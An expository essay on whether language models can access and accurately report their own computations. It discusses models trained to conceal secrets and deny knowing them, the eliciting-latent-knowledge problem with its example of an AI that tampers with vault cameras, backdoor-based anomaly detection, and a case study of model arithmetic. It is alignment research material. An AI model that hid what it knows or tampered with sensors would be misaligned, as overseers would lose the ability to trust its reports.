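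Researchers can check whether the trained model is inferring its reports from outside by training a different model on the same reports, as Li and colleagues did. If the other model does as well, the reports don't require inside access. On another task, they trained models to describe what kinds of text activate a given feature of Llama-3.1-8B, with the feature itself inserted into the explaining model's activations. Llama-3.1-8B scored 76 out of 100, and the much larger Llama-3.1-70B scored at most 74. But Llama-3-8B, an earlier version, scored 77. Having similar activations helped, so any model that can read the same internal format has the advantage, not only the model being described.

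Training can also link a model's reports to its own behaviour when the training examples describe another model. In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues trained models to explain the predictions of similar models. The explanations often matched the trained model's own current behaviour better than that of the model they were supposed to describe. Simple imitation would have made them match the other model better. The effect occurred only while the two models behaved similarly, so training seems to have strengthened a connection between the model's explanations and its own behaviour that fitted the examples closely enough.

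None of this guarantees that a trained report uses the right signal. Rubin and colleagues mention work in which accurate reports relied on information that was only correlated with the signal, and in which training on interventions reduced the problem. For the odd-and-even model, an investigator could train the model to name the digit it used while leaving every number ending in 7 out of the training. If the model then names 7 correctly, it has done more than memorize an answer for each of the other nine digits. The investigator should then replace the internal signal for 7 with the signal for 3 while the input still ends in 7. The model will answer 3 if it reads its own signal and 7 if it has learned to look at the input again.

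### When a model denies what it uses

A model may be able to report information even when it doesn't. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to use a fact while denying that they knew it. One model gave advice that suited a female user, but when asked for the user's gender, it said it had no information. Another gave hints about a secret word, such as "gold", without writing the word. Each model did well on tasks that required the hidden fact, so it was clearly using that fact.

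The researchers could read some of the secrets from the model's activations. In their examples, the activations contained strong signals for "female" while the model denied that it knew. But the most effective methods used only text. The researchers wrote the beginning of the model's reply, such as "My secret is:", and let the model continue, or had it write the user's side of the conversation. Training had taught the model to keep the secret in its usual role, which these methods partly avoided. The model could therefore report the fact all along, though not in answer to a direct question.

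These models had learned to conceal something, but an ordinary model's denials can also hide information. When Lederman and Mahowald's models denied an injection, their middle layers often favoured "yes" over "no" 10 to 1,000 times more strongly than without an injection, but the last layers then suppressed this preference. One of Ferrara's models always gave the same answer when asked whether anything had changed, but it stated lower confidence after a real alteration. Its confidence separated altered from sham runs with a score of 0.647, compared with the chance level of 0.5 for its answers.

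If the odd-and-even model replies that it doesn't know which digit it used, the investigator should ask in other ways before concluding that the digit is not reportable. They could start the reply with "The digit I used was", ask the model to choose among ten digits, or look at the probabilities it gives to each. They should also try the same questions on runs where they have replaced the digit signal, because a model that has to name a digit will name one whether or not it has access to the right one. If its choices never follow the signal, they should check that the same questions work on a model trained to report the digit, because the failure is informative only if the questions could have drawn out a correct report.

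## When a computation depends on a fact that cannot be read out of it

A model that has learned to deny a secret still contains the secret, and an investigator can sometimes extract it by asking in the right way. A network's answers might also conceivably depend on a fact that nobody could extract, because the network computes its answers without ever computing the fact.

This possibility matters most for the problem of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), which the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that studies the theory of AI alignment, described in a 2021 report. The usual example, which ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022) also uses, is a diamond in a vault. An AI system predicts very accurately what the vault's cameras will show, and its operators use the predictions to choose actions that should keep the diamond safe. After an action, the cameras may show a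 diamond because it is still there, or because a thief has left a fake or tampered with the cameras. The predicted pictures look the same in either case, so the operators want the system to report which case it predicts.

Rewarding correct answers may not be enough to get a system to report what it knows. *Prizes for ELK proposals* says the system might learn to translate its own model of events into human terms, or it might learn to predict what a person would conclude from the camera footage and say that. Both methods give the same answers as long as the footage isn't misleading.

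Both descriptions assume that something in the system distinguishes a real diamond from a convincing picture. Paul Christiano questioned this assumption in ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* (2022). He suggested that a system might predict the picture correctly in both cases even if no efficient procedure, inside or outside the system, could tell them apart. His main example comes from number theory.

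### A test that some composite numbers pass

The Fermat test checks whether a number n is prime. It raises a smaller number a, called the base, to the power n and divides the result by n. If the remainder is a, n passes. For example, 7 passes with base 2 because 2^7 is 128, which leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 7. With the same base, 9 fails because 2^9 is 512, which leaves a remainder of 8 when divided by 9.

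Every prime passes with every base. Most composite numbers (numbers that are products of smaller factors) fail with at least half of the bases, so trying a few bases usually shows that they are composite. The exceptions are the Carmichael numbers, which are composite but pass every time. The smallest is 561 (3 × 11 × 17).

Fermat's little theorem explains why 561 passes. If p is a prime that does not divide a, then a^(p−1) leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by p. For the primes 3, 11 and 17, the exponents p−1 are 2, 10 and 16, which all divide 560. So if one of these primes does not divide a, then a^560 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by it, and a^561 leaves the same remainder as a. If the prime does divide a, both a and a^561 leave 0. In both cases the prime divides a^561 − a. Since this holds for all three primes, their product, 561, also divides a^561 − a, so 561 passes the test.

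A prime n meets the same condition trivially, because its only prime factor is n itself and n−1 divides n−1. The number 561 meets it through a coincidence among its three prime factors. Christiano calls these two different mechanisms for the same output.

The coincidence can do harm when someone searches for numbers that pass the Fermat test. Suppose an engineer needs a large prime with a property that is rare among primes but common among composite numbers. A program that tries numbers with that property until one passes the test may well return a Carmichael number. Similarly, a system that searches for actions after which the cameras will show a diamond may find one that tampers with the cameras, if tampering is easier than guarding the vault.

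### The factors in the working

To run the test on 561, a computer can start with 2 and square repeatedly, multiplying by an extra 2 where necessary and keeping only the remainder after division by 561. The exponent goes through 1, 2, 4, 8, 17, 35, 70, 140, 280 and 560, which takes far fewer multiplications than multiplying by 2 each time. One more multiplication by 2 would bring the exponent to 561, but a remainder of 1 at exponent 560 already settles the result. The table shows the last five remainders for base 2 and, for comparison, base 50.

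| Power | Remainder with base 2 | Remainder with base 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 35 | 263 | 560 |
| 70 | 166 | 1 |
| 140 | 67 | 1 |
| 280 | 1 | 1 |
| 560 | 1 | 1 |

The 67 in the middle column proves that 561 is composite. Its square leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 561, so 561 divides 67² − 1, which equals 66 × 68. A prime that divides the product of two numbers must divide at least one of them. If 561 were prime, it would therefore divide 66 or 68, but it is larger than both. The factors of 561 must be split between 66 and 68. The largest number that divides both 561 and 66 is 33, the largest that divides both 561 and 68 is 17, and 33 × 17 is 561.

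The Fermat test computes 67 and then only squares it. The square leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 561, which is evidence that 561 is composite. If 561 were prime, the only remainders whose squares leave 1 would be 1 and 560 (equivalent to −1). An intervention of the kind used on neural networks confirms that the test does not use this evidence. Replacing 67 with 560 removes the evidence, but 561 still passes because 560 squared also leaves 1.

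*Primality Testing* (Valiant, 2026), a set of lecture notes, describes a better test that Gary Miller and Michael Rabin developed around 1976. It goes through the same powers but also checks whether any remainder other than 1 and −1 has a square that leaves remainder 1. On 561 with base 2, it finds 67, which the previous test also computes but does not use, and correctly answers "composite". Replacing 67 with 560 would change its answer to "prime".

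An unlucky choice of base can mislead even a reader who knows what to look for. With base 50, the remainders for 561 go straight from −1 to 1, as they could for a prime. Only ten of the 560 possible bases let 561 pass Miller and Rabin's test, so trying a second base at random nearly always works.

The order of the multiplications matters too. A computer could instead raise the base to the powers 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on up to 512, then multiply the results for 16, 32 and 512, since 16 + 32 + 512 = 560. With base 2, the remainders are 2, 4, 16, 256, 460, 103, 511, 256, 460 and 103. The final product again leaves remainder 1, but 67 never appears. Two programs can therefore run the same test on the same number and get the same result, while only one produces the number that reveals the factors. A reader of the other program has to do more work to find them.

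### A determinant that counts on a matching

Christiano's other example is a calculation that shows an assignment of people to jobs exists without showing what it is. Ann and Bob have two jobs to do, one each. A table has a row for each person and a column for each job, with some nonzero number where the person can do the job and 0 where they can't. A perfect matching gives each person a job they can do.

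If Ann's row is (a, b) and Bob's is (c, d), the determinant of the table is ad − bc. The product ad is nonzero only if Ann can do the first job and Bob the second, and bc is nonzero only if Ann can do the second job and Bob the first. A nonzero determinant therefore proves that at least one matching exists. With rows (3, 5) and (2, 7), the determinant is 21 − 10, or 11.

The number 11 does not identify an assignment, because rows (11, 0) and (0, 1) also give 11 but allow only the first, while rows (0, −11) and (1, 0) give 11 but allow only the second. Two people give only two products, which are easy to look at separately, but 30 people give more than 10^32, and the standard method never computes them. Instead, it subtracts multiples of one row from another to produce zeros. In the small table, subtracting two thirds of Ann's row from Bob's leaves Bob with (0, 11/3). The entry 11/3 already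 mixes the two assignments, and multiplying it by 3 gives 11.

An efficient procedure can still recover a matching. It replaces one entry with 0 and computes the determinant again. If the determinant is still nonzero, a matching exists without that pairing. Replacing the 3 gives a determinant of −10, so Ann can do the second job and Bob the first. In a larger table, repeating this step removes pairings until only a matching is left.

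A determinant of 0 also has two possible causes. Either there is no matching, or the products cancel. For example, the rows (2, 3) and (4, 6) give 12 − 12 = 0, although both assignments are possible. Choosing new random numbers for the nonzero entries almost always prevents cancellation, so this case is easy to recognise as well.

The product of two primes, each hundreds of digits long, almost always fails the Fermat test, and the failure proves that the number has smaller factors. But nobody has published an efficient way to find those factors on an ordinary computer. The test's output therefore depends on a structure that seems infeasible to recover from the computation. Answering Christiano's question requires less than recovering the whole structure. He asks only whether we can always tell which of two mechanisms produced an output, such as whether a number passed because it is prime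 or because it is a Carmichael number.

### What follows if nothing can tell the cases apart

A discriminator is a procedure that tells two mechanisms apart. Christiano argues that if no efficient discriminator can tell real diamonds from faked pictures of them, the main approaches to eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) all fail.

Designing a reward that honest answers maximise can work only if a network of practical size can carry out a computation that separates the two cases, because training can find only computations that such a network can carry out. If there is no such computation, a larger reward won't help. Similarly, rewarding a network for identifying primes would be useless if no efficient test for them existed.

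There is no practical way to read the answer from the network's activations either, however well someone understands the network. If someone could efficiently determine from the activations whether the system expected a real diamond, then running the network and reading its activations would together be a discriminator, which the premise rules out.

The argument is valid, but it depends heavily on the word "efficient". A discriminator that took a thousand times as long to run as the network would be too slow for training but might still be practical for a few important decisions. The argument fully applies only if the discriminator would take too long to run even once.

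In such a case, according to ARC's post, the system in some sense "doesn't know" whether the cameras will show the truth, and could not answer honestly even if it were trying to. Christiano warns against concluding that the system is only ignorant, not misaligned, while "knowledge" remains so vague, because this "facilitates sweeping all failures into the gaps that we don't understand". The system would still be choosing effective actions that disempower people, which is worth preventing whether we call it misalignment or ignorance.

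The warning is a good reason to specify a reader when making claims about access. "The Fermat test doesn't know that 561 is composite" could mean that the test does not use the evidence, that the evidence does not appear in its intermediate results, or that no efficient procedure could find the evidence. For base 2 and the first order of multiplication, only the first is true.

### How likely it is

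Christiano hoped that sufficiently distinct mechanisms can always be told apart. For every pair of clearly distinct mechanisms he knew of in 2022, there was a known efficient way to do so. It would also be odd for a hidden structure to affect what a computation does without leaving a detectable trace. Still, he gave only about a 20% chance that some precise version of the claim is both true and strong enough to rule out undetected tampering.

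One reason to doubt the claim is that it would apply to every computation, including those in number theory and physics, and failing to find counterexamples is weak evidence for such a general claim. Counterexamples are also hard to recognise without a definition of "distinct mechanisms", since anyone can defend the claim by declaring that the two mechanisms in a proposed counterexample are the same.

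The other reason is that a discriminator may exist but be hard to find. Miller and Rabin's test is more complicated than Fermat's, and there is no obvious way to derive it automatically from Fermat's. Training might find a computation like the Fermat test and never find the better one. Until the 1970s, people had the Fermat test but not the better one. A general recipe for building discriminators would have had to turn the Fermat test into one of the better tests discovered that decade, without using any further facts about numbers.

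One reader of the post objected that the Fermat test illustrates a lack of ability rather than a problem of alignment. An AI system can't foresee a form of tampering it has never encountered, the reader argued, and it can hardly use a method it knows nothing about. Christiano replied that the system only needs to predict the result. It can search through many actions for one after which the cameras will show a diamond, just as a program can search through many numbers for one that passes the test. This reply answers the objection when the system correctly predicts how the tampering will affect the cameras, but not when its model leaves out the tampering entirely.

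Another reader asked whether people who cannot distinguish the two cases are asking for something coherent. They are in the number example, because 561 is composite whether or not anyone can check efficiently. This is less clear for concepts such as human wellbeing, where people might disagree about a strange case even if they knew all the facts.

A third reader distinguished the claim that every network has a discriminator from the claim that some general method can take any network and produce its discriminator. Interpretability needs something like the second claim. Christiano agreed that the second claim is implausible as stated, because someone could deliberately scramble a program to hide how it works. But training that found the scrambled program would also have had to find whatever was used to scramble it. Christiano therefore hoped for a method that produces the discriminator from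 the network and a short hint, where the hint is no harder to learn than the network.

### Attempts to make the question precise

Later work has clarified parts of the problem but not settled it. ARC's *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025) proposes a formal conjecture about surprising behaviour in reversible circuits, which are built from logic gates so that every output comes from exactly one input. A circuit with 30 input bits and 30 output bits has about a million inputs that end in ten zeros. If the circuit scrambles its inputs thoroughly, each of these has about a 1 in 1,024 chance of producing an output that also ends in ten zeros, so we would expect about a thousand such cases. The chance of finding none is roughly e^(−1024), which has more than 400 zeros after the decimal point before the first nonzero digit.

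A circuit with no such cases must therefore have some special structure. The conjecture is that this structure can always be pointed out, in the sense that an efficient checking program would accept every circuit with no such cases, given the right hint of reasonable length, while for 99% of random circuits no hint would make it accept. If the conjecture is false, ARC may lose faith that neural networks can be explained in the way it hopes. Even if it is true, finding the hints could be infeasible. An explanation of a circuit's general behaviour also need not show why it gave a particular output on a particular input.

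*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) formally defines ELK using causal influence diagrams. These are graphs whose arrows show which variables affect which, with separate nodes for an agent's decisions and rewards. In one example, an AI system reads reports of temperature, rainfall and wind, and its developers want to ask it about sunshine, which nobody measured. The system's answer is honest if it gives the value that its own model of the weather makes most probable.

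A theorem shows that rewarding correct answers can't guarantee honesty. If evaluators judge every answer correctly during training but would make mistakes in some other situation, an agent that reports its own beliefs earns the same reward as one that predicts the evaluators' verdicts. A training method with no bias between equally capable agents may therefore produce either. If the evaluators also make predictable mistakes during training, every fully capable agent will predict their verdicts rather than report its own beliefs. Real training methods are biased towards some of these agents over others, and the theorem leaves open whether developers could use that bias to favour honesty.

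The theorem does not address Christiano's question. Friedl and colleagues assume that the agent and its developers describe the world with the same variables, and that the agent uses its model optimally. They also ignore limits on computing power. An agent that understood arithmetic and saw the number 561 would therefore count as believing it composite, whatever computation it ran. In their framework the agent can always answer honestly, and the difficulty is getting training to select an agent that does. Christiano worries that the network may have no way to compute the honest answer.

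ARC had hoped to explain why a network normally predicts a safe diamond, and then to flag any case where the same prediction arises in another way. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, an ARC researcher reports that this approach, called mechanistic anomaly detection, is now mostly on hold and that nobody has turned it into a well-defined conjecture. Christiano's *Returning to ARC* (2026) divides the current programme into two bets: that all computational phenomena have good explanations, and that finding these explanations for neural networks is tractable. Christiano thinks the first is very likely but gives the second less than even odds.

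The same ARC researcher draws on cryptography to argue that finished weights may be the wrong place to look. Most cryptographers believe indistinguishability obfuscation is possible. This technique rewrites a program so that it behaves as before but its code reveals very little. If two programs of the same size always give the same outputs, no efficient observer can tell which of them a rewritten version came from. For example, one program could tell odd numbers from even ones by the last digit, and another by long division. After either was rewritten, an investigator could study every step of the result and still be unable to tell which method the original used. ARC therefore plans to monitor networks during training and record each new structure as it forms.

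### Whether trained networks do this

People build obfuscated programs deliberately, and there is no evident reason why ordinary training would produce one. No trained network is known to depend on a fact that every efficient method would fail to extract from its computation. A linear probe failed to recover the parity in the shuffled-object networks, but a simple program could compute it from the order encoded in their activations, so they are not an example.

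ARC's 2022 post on anomaly detection suggested ways to look for harder cases. One is to train a network to do an ordinary task but also respond to a secret trigger, called a backdoor, and then test whether a detector can recognise the runs in which the trigger caused the output. Another is to use unmodified language models. When a model writes a story, a character may answer a question wrongly because the model hasn't learned the answer, or because the model represents the character as not knowing it. A detector would be given many examples of the first kind and have to flag the second.

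Detectors often look for unusual patterns in the activations. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) notes that adversaries can disguise those patterns, and instead uses influence functions, which estimate how much individual training examples contributed to an output. A disguise that defeats one detector does not show that every efficient detector would fail, so another method may still work.

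Primes would make a good test case for a trained network, because an investigator can label the examples without a discriminator. Whenever 6k+1, 12k+1 and 18k+1 are all prime, their product is a Carmichael number. With k = 1, this gives 7 × 13 × 19, or 1,729. The investigator could train a network to predict the result of the Fermat test, and then train a probe on its activations to separate these products from primes of similar size. The products all leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 36, so the investigator should choose primes that do too, or the probe might learn only that difference.

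If the probe succeeded on new numbers, including Carmichael numbers built in other ways, the two mechanisms would be distinguishable in that network. If it failed, some other efficient reader might still be able to distinguish them. Ruling that out would take a mathematical proof, probably one that rests on an unproven assumption from cryptography.

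## A worked judgement: how language models add two-digit numbers

A person who adds 36 and 59 on paper usually starts with the last digits. Six and nine make 15, so they write down the 5, carry the 1, and add 3, 5 and 1 to get 9. Claude 3.5 Haiku also answers 95, but Lindsey and colleagues found that it uses a different method. When they asked the model how it did the sum, it described the method used on paper. Researchers have studied addition in this model and several others closely enough to judge the case by all four grades of access.

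### Two paths to 95

Lindsey and colleagues traced the sum in their replacement model, the more interpretable network that imitates the original's MLPs. To label its features, they ran all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and plotted which sums activated each feature. A feature that responds to the last digits of the two numbers appears as a regular grid, and one that responds to the size of the total appears as a diagonal band.

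Some of the features estimate the total. Features for adding a number near 57 feed a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60, which feeds another for a sum near 92. Other features work out the last digit. Features for a number ending in 9 feed a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9, which feeds another for a sum ending in 5. Together, the estimate and the last digit give 95. Any estimate from 91 to 99 would have worked, because 95 would still be the closest number ending in 5.

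In this description, the model adds without carrying a 1. It estimates the total from the whole numbers, so the estimate already includes the ten that 6 and 9 produce. Someone adding on paper has to carry that ten because the digits in the tens column don't include it.

The feature for 6 and 9 works like an entry in a memorised table of single-digit sums. The model needs some such intermediate step because a feature that adds one contribution from each number and switches on above a threshold can't detect a total directly. To detect every sum of 5, for example, it would have to respond to both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. But 1 + 3 and 2 + 4 together contain the same four contributions, so the feature would also respond to at least one of them, although neither makes 5.

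### A bag of heuristics and a helix

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) examined single neurons in four open models, including GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3-8B. In Llama3-8B, about 200 neurons (1.5%) in each middle and later layer were enough to produce most of the correct answers. The researchers matched 91% of these neurons to simple rules. One neuron, for example, responds to subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180 and makes those results more likely. Each neuron makes the right answer only slightly more likely, but many together make it the most likely one. The researchers call this a "bag of heuristics". When they switched off all the neurons for one type of rule, accuracy on the problems that rule covers fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points.

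In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) describe the activations for a number in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B using a straight line and four circles. The position along the line grows with the number, while the positions on the circles complete a full turn every 2, 5, 10 and 100 steps, respectively. A line combined with a circle makes a helix. They propose that the models add two numbers by adding their angles on the circles, like turning the hand of a clock.

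On the circle that repeats every 10 steps, 36 is at 216 degrees and 59 is at 324. These add up to 540 degrees, which is one full turn plus 180 degrees, the position of every number ending in 5. On the circle that repeats every 100 steps, the angles are 129.6 and 212.4 degrees, and their total of 342 is the position of 95. Neighbouring numbers are only 3.6 degrees apart on this circle, so a small error could turn 95 into 94 or 96. On the 10-step circle they are 36 degrees apart. The 100-step circle therefore gives the rough size of the sum and the 10-step circle gives a reliable last digit, much like the two paths in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

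Nikankin and colleagues deny that the models follow a single algorithm, while Kantamneni and Tegmark name one. The accounts can't just be describing different models, because both cover GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B. Much of the difference comes from describing the computation at different levels. A neuron that responds to sums ending in 5 is one rule in Nikankin and colleagues' bag, but it also picks out a position on Kantamneni and Tegmark's circle that repeats every 10 steps. When Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced the inputs of GPT-J's most important neurons with combinations of a few waves and straight lines, the model kept about 75% of the performance it had with the real inputs. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, connect the two levels more directly. They found 28 neurons in one layer of Llama-3.1-8B that take part in addition. These neurons fall into separate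 groups, and each group computes the sum for one period.

The accounts still differ on whether one mechanism handles every pair of digits. A model that adds angles would use the same operation to get the last digit 5 from 6 and 9 as to get 1 from 7 and 4, whereas a bag of rules might use different neurons for each pair. By Davies's test for a common cause, a model that adds angles would have tacit knowledge of a general rule for last digits, while a model with a separate entry for each pair would have tacit knowledge only of many small rules. The step that combines the two helices would settle this, but Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate it. They also found that the helix for the total mattered less in Llama3.1-8B than in the other two models.

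Claude 3.5 Haiku appears to use separate entries in a table. But the replacement model has to represent everything with features that are mostly inactive, so it might split a smooth rotation into what look like separate entries.

Even a general rule for last digits would not be the full rule of addition. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization* (2026) reports that some models' internal representations of numbers improved with training, but their accuracy still collapsed on numbers with more digits.

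### The content: 6 + 9 ends in 5

When Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, its activations contain the information that the numbers end in 6 and 9 and that the total ends in 5. The mapping from the numbers' last digits to the total's last digit is in the weights.

The content is present, with the replacement model as the reader. This reader has 30 million features, so it could in principle have computed the digits itself. However, Lindsey and colleagues trained it to reproduce what the MLPs do, without labels for last digits, so it is less likely than a large probe to have learned the addition table independently.

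The best evidence that the model uses the content comes from a citation to the journal *Polymer*. Volume 36 appeared in 1995, and the model can predict that year by adding 36 to 1959, the year before the journal began. The feature for 6 and 9 is active here too. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced it with the feature for 9 and 9, the predicted year changed to 1998, as expected, since 9 + 9 ends in 8.

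Still, this is a single example, and a fuller test would include replacements that should not change the answer, such as the feature for 7 and 8, whose sum also ends in 5. Other interventions by Anthropic's researchers are a reason for caution. When they suppressed the features for a number ending in 6 in the original sum, the model answered 98, as if it had added 9 to itself. By the same logic, suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 should have given 92, but the model answered 91.

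### Reusing the adder and reusing the result

The feature for 6 and 9 is also active in texts that contain no explicit sum. In one table of astronomical measurements, an observation starts at minute 6, and earlier ones lasted 38 or 39 minutes. The feature becomes active as the model predicts that this observation will end at minute 45. Lindsey and colleagues also found it active in a table of monthly costs.

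The citation, measurement and cost examples show that the model uses the same adder for many purposes. Availability also requires that a different computation can use the result. Lindsey and colleagues examined this with the expression (4 + 5) * 3, which the model correctly evaluates as 27. The features for 4 + 5 push the model towards answering "9", and they also feed a circuit that uses 9 as an intermediate value when other features indicate that the expression continues.

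Lindsey and colleagues call this graph suggestive, and it concerns a different sum. A direct test for 6 and 9 would use (6 + 9) * 3. Replacing the feature for 6 and 9 with the one for 9 and 9 should change the intermediate value from 15 to 18 and the answer from 45 to 54.

Feucht and colleagues ran a similar test on Llama-3.1-8B, using sums and questions such as "Which month is six months after August?" They took the part of the activations that carried the result of 6 + 8 and inserted it while the model was answering a question about months. The model tended to answer "February", which is month 14 if you keep counting past December. It would have answered "14" if it had only repeated the sum, or the correct month for the original question if the insertion had had no effect. The model must therefore have converted the inserted number into a month, which is good evidence that its computation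 for months can use the result of an ordinary sum. Similar transfers gave the predicted answer at least 40% of the time for months, weekdays and hours.

The transfer also worked in the other direction. When Feucht and colleagues put the result for "six months after August" into an ordinary sum, the model tended to answer 14, or sometimes 114. For questions the model had answered with the wrong month, such as the month twenty months after October, the transfer still revealed the correct sum in 63% of cases. In those cases, the model failed when converting the sum to a month.

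### Symbols, words and code

If the result of an addition is widely available, the format of the problem should not matter much. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) tested this in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, using three Llama-3 models and problems written as symbols, Python code and short stories. For each format, they ranked neurons by how much replacing their activations changed the answer, then kept those that ranked highly in all three formats.

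For addition and subtraction, the models performed almost as well as normal when the researchers kept only 100 to 500 shared neurons per layer and set the other neurons in the later layers to their average activation. Performance fell quickly when they removed the shared neurons, but removing the same number of random neurons had little effect.

Naganna and colleagues then took problems that a model solved as code or as a story but not as symbols. They copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one. Copying about 50 neurons per layer corrected more than 97% of the addition and subtraction errors, while copying random neurons corrected almost none. They conclude that the failures came from the state of a shared circuit, not from different circuits.

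That conclusion is plausible for the formats they tested, but the transfer is weaker evidence of availability than the 97% figure suggests. The model had already worked out the answer in the successful run, so the copied neurons may have carried the finished answer. A stricter test would copy only the neurons for the last digit, and take them from a different sum. For example, it could copy them from 25 + 49 (74) in code to 36 + 59 (95) in symbols. An answer of 74 would mean that the neurons carried the whole result, and 95 would mean that they had no effect. An answer of 94 would show that the model had combined the new last digit with its own estimate.

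The shared neurons also don't always do the same thing in each format. Naganna and colleagues sorted them into families by the rules they follow, such as responding to a range of results. Only 53.9% of the shared neurons for addition belonged to exactly the same families in all three formats, although the families overlapped considerably for most of the rest. The study covers only neurons at the last position of the prompt in base models, which have not had the further training that turns a model into an assistant.

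Writing the numbers themselves as words lowers accuracy much more. *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (de Varda, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 open models on problems such as "44 + 22 =" and "forty-four plus twenty-two equals". Median accuracy was 87.4% with digits, 36.4% with English words and 6.8% with Italian words. For each format, the researchers listed the 1% of units that contributed most to the answer. On average, only 14.5% of the units on either the digit list or the English list were on both.

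Within each format, the models were more likely to solve a problem if they used the circuit for digits, and they almost always failed when they hardly used it. So a model can have a working adder that it doesn't use on some inputs. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) treats Llama's shared circuit as grounds for trusting the model with new kinds of addition, provided the model keeps using the circuit and the circuit keeps controlling the output.

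### Stating that 6 + 9 is 15

Claude 3.5 Haiku can state the content. When explaining the sum, it wrote that it had added the ones and that 6 + 9 is 15. This is true, and it matches one of the two paths, which worked out the last digit from 6 and 9.

Nothing published shows that this statement depended on the feature for 6 and 9. Lindsey and colleagues traced how the model produced the answer "95" in that conversation, but not how it produced the explanation that followed. The model could have written "6+9=15" from memory of similar explanations, or it could have done a new addition as it wrote. A new addition might well use the same feature, since many contexts activate it. The feature would then cause the statement, but the statement would still not be a report of what happened during the first sum.

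An experimenter could distinguish these cases by replacing the feature at different times. If replacing it while the model writes "6+9=" changes the next number to 18, the statement depends on the same feature. To test whether the statement also depends on the earlier sum, the experimenter would replace the feature only where the model first answered, while keeping "95" in the text. If the explanation then contained a sum ending in 8, the model would have drawn on its earlier activations, since nothing in the text would lead to that sum.

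### The procedure: "carried the 1"

The rest of the explanation does not match what Lindsey and colleagues found. The model wrote that it had carried the 1 and then added 3, 5 and 1. The researchers attribute the mismatch to how the model was trained. It learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training data, most of which people wrote, but it learned to add when training adjusted its weights until the answers were right, without instructions from any text. Anthropic's plain-language summary, *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model*, describes the model as apparently "unaware" of its own strategies.

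Before accepting that the explanation was false, we should ask whether the model carried a 1 in some way that the replacement model missed. Studies of other models show how hard this is to settle. In one experiment in *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, a signal in a model's middle layers that looked like the carry was probably the tens digit of the answer. The two always went together in the examples used, and the test failed completely on random examples, in which they could vary separately.

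In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, Dalton (2026) used probes to read carries from the activations of Olmo-3-7B, an open model. Dalton then tried to change a carry in problems where this should alter exactly one digit of the answer. Distributed alignment search produced the predicted answer in 12.5% of 64 cases in the fully trained model, and activation patching never did. So there is no good evidence that Olmo uses these carries, although, as Dalton points out, the interventions may have targeted the wrong place or assumed the wrong kind of signal.

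A model that writes out its working, by contrast, could be giving an accurate report when it writes "I carried the 1." When Dalton blocked the fully trained Olmo's attention to its own written statements about carries, the model's later predictions changed more than when Dalton blocked random statements. This doesn't show that the model uses the value in the statement. Testing that would require changing the written 1 to a 0.

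The model's account of 36 + 59 was probably wrong as a description of its computation, but it is less clear that the account should be read as one. Lindsey and colleagues briefly asked it how it got the answer, which a person might take as a request to justify the answer or to show how such sums are normally done. Carrying the 1 is a good justification of 95, whatever method produced it. *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves* (Sarkar, 2024) notes that people rarely explain their behaviour by describing low-level psychological or neural processes, and that their explanations are still useful in everyday life.

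Sarkar nevertheless doubts that models could do any better, because a model produces its explanation in a separate run, which Sarkar thinks has no access to the earlier process. But attention can carry information forward from the positions where the model worked out the sum. Whether the model uses that information when it explains itself is an empirical question that a single reply can't settle.

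### Separating the two explanations

An easy first step would be to ask a more precise question. The experimenter could tell the model that the question is about the computation that produced its answer, not the usual method, and then ask it to choose between carrying, combining an estimate with a last digit, and recalling the whole sum. If the model had only misunderstood the original question, its explanation should change.

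A correct choice would not show that the model has access to its own computation, because the choice might rest on general information about how language models add. Claude 3.5 Haiku came out in October 2024, before Anthropic published its findings in March 2025, but later models may have been trained on text about them. A better test would compare two models trained to add by different methods, one that carries and one that combines an estimate with a last digit. Both should be given the same written explanations of arithmetic.

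The experimenter would first intervene on each model to confirm its method. In the carrying model, removing the carry from 36 + 59 should change the answer to 85. In the other model, removing any signal that resembles a carry should have no effect, but lowering the estimate from 92 to 82 should change the answer to 85.

The experimenter would then ask each model both the original question and the precise one. If the models only imitate human explanations, both should describe carrying in answer to either question. If the original question was the problem, both might describe carrying when asked it, but each should identify its own method when asked the precise one. If the precise question leads both to describe an estimate and a last digit, they are probably repeating general knowledge about language models.

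Even if each model identifies its own method, the experimenter should replace an internal signal that distinguishes the methods and check whether the model's description changes.

*What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) shows why this needs a careful control. Eftekharizadeh gave models multiple-choice questions along with a claim that an expert had chosen a particular wrong answer. In three models, this made that answer 64 to 68 percentage points more common, but their explanations rarely mentioned the expert. Changing an internal direction that carried the expert's choice clearly affected how one model explained its answer, but a direction found in the same way from scrambled labels reproduced 61 to 76% of that effect. The experimenter with the two adding models should therefore compare the real signal with one found from scrambled labels, and check that both edits change the activations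 by similar amounts. If the real signal does no better, the experiment has not established access, but it has not ruled it out either, since the model may use another route.

### The verdicts

The table gives the verdicts for Claude 3.5 Haiku, with relevant evidence from other models. "Content" refers to the fact that 6 + 9 ends in 5, and "procedure" refers to combining an estimate with a last digit. The final row covers tacit knowledge.

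| Claim | Verdict | Evidence | Weakest point |
|---|---|---|---|
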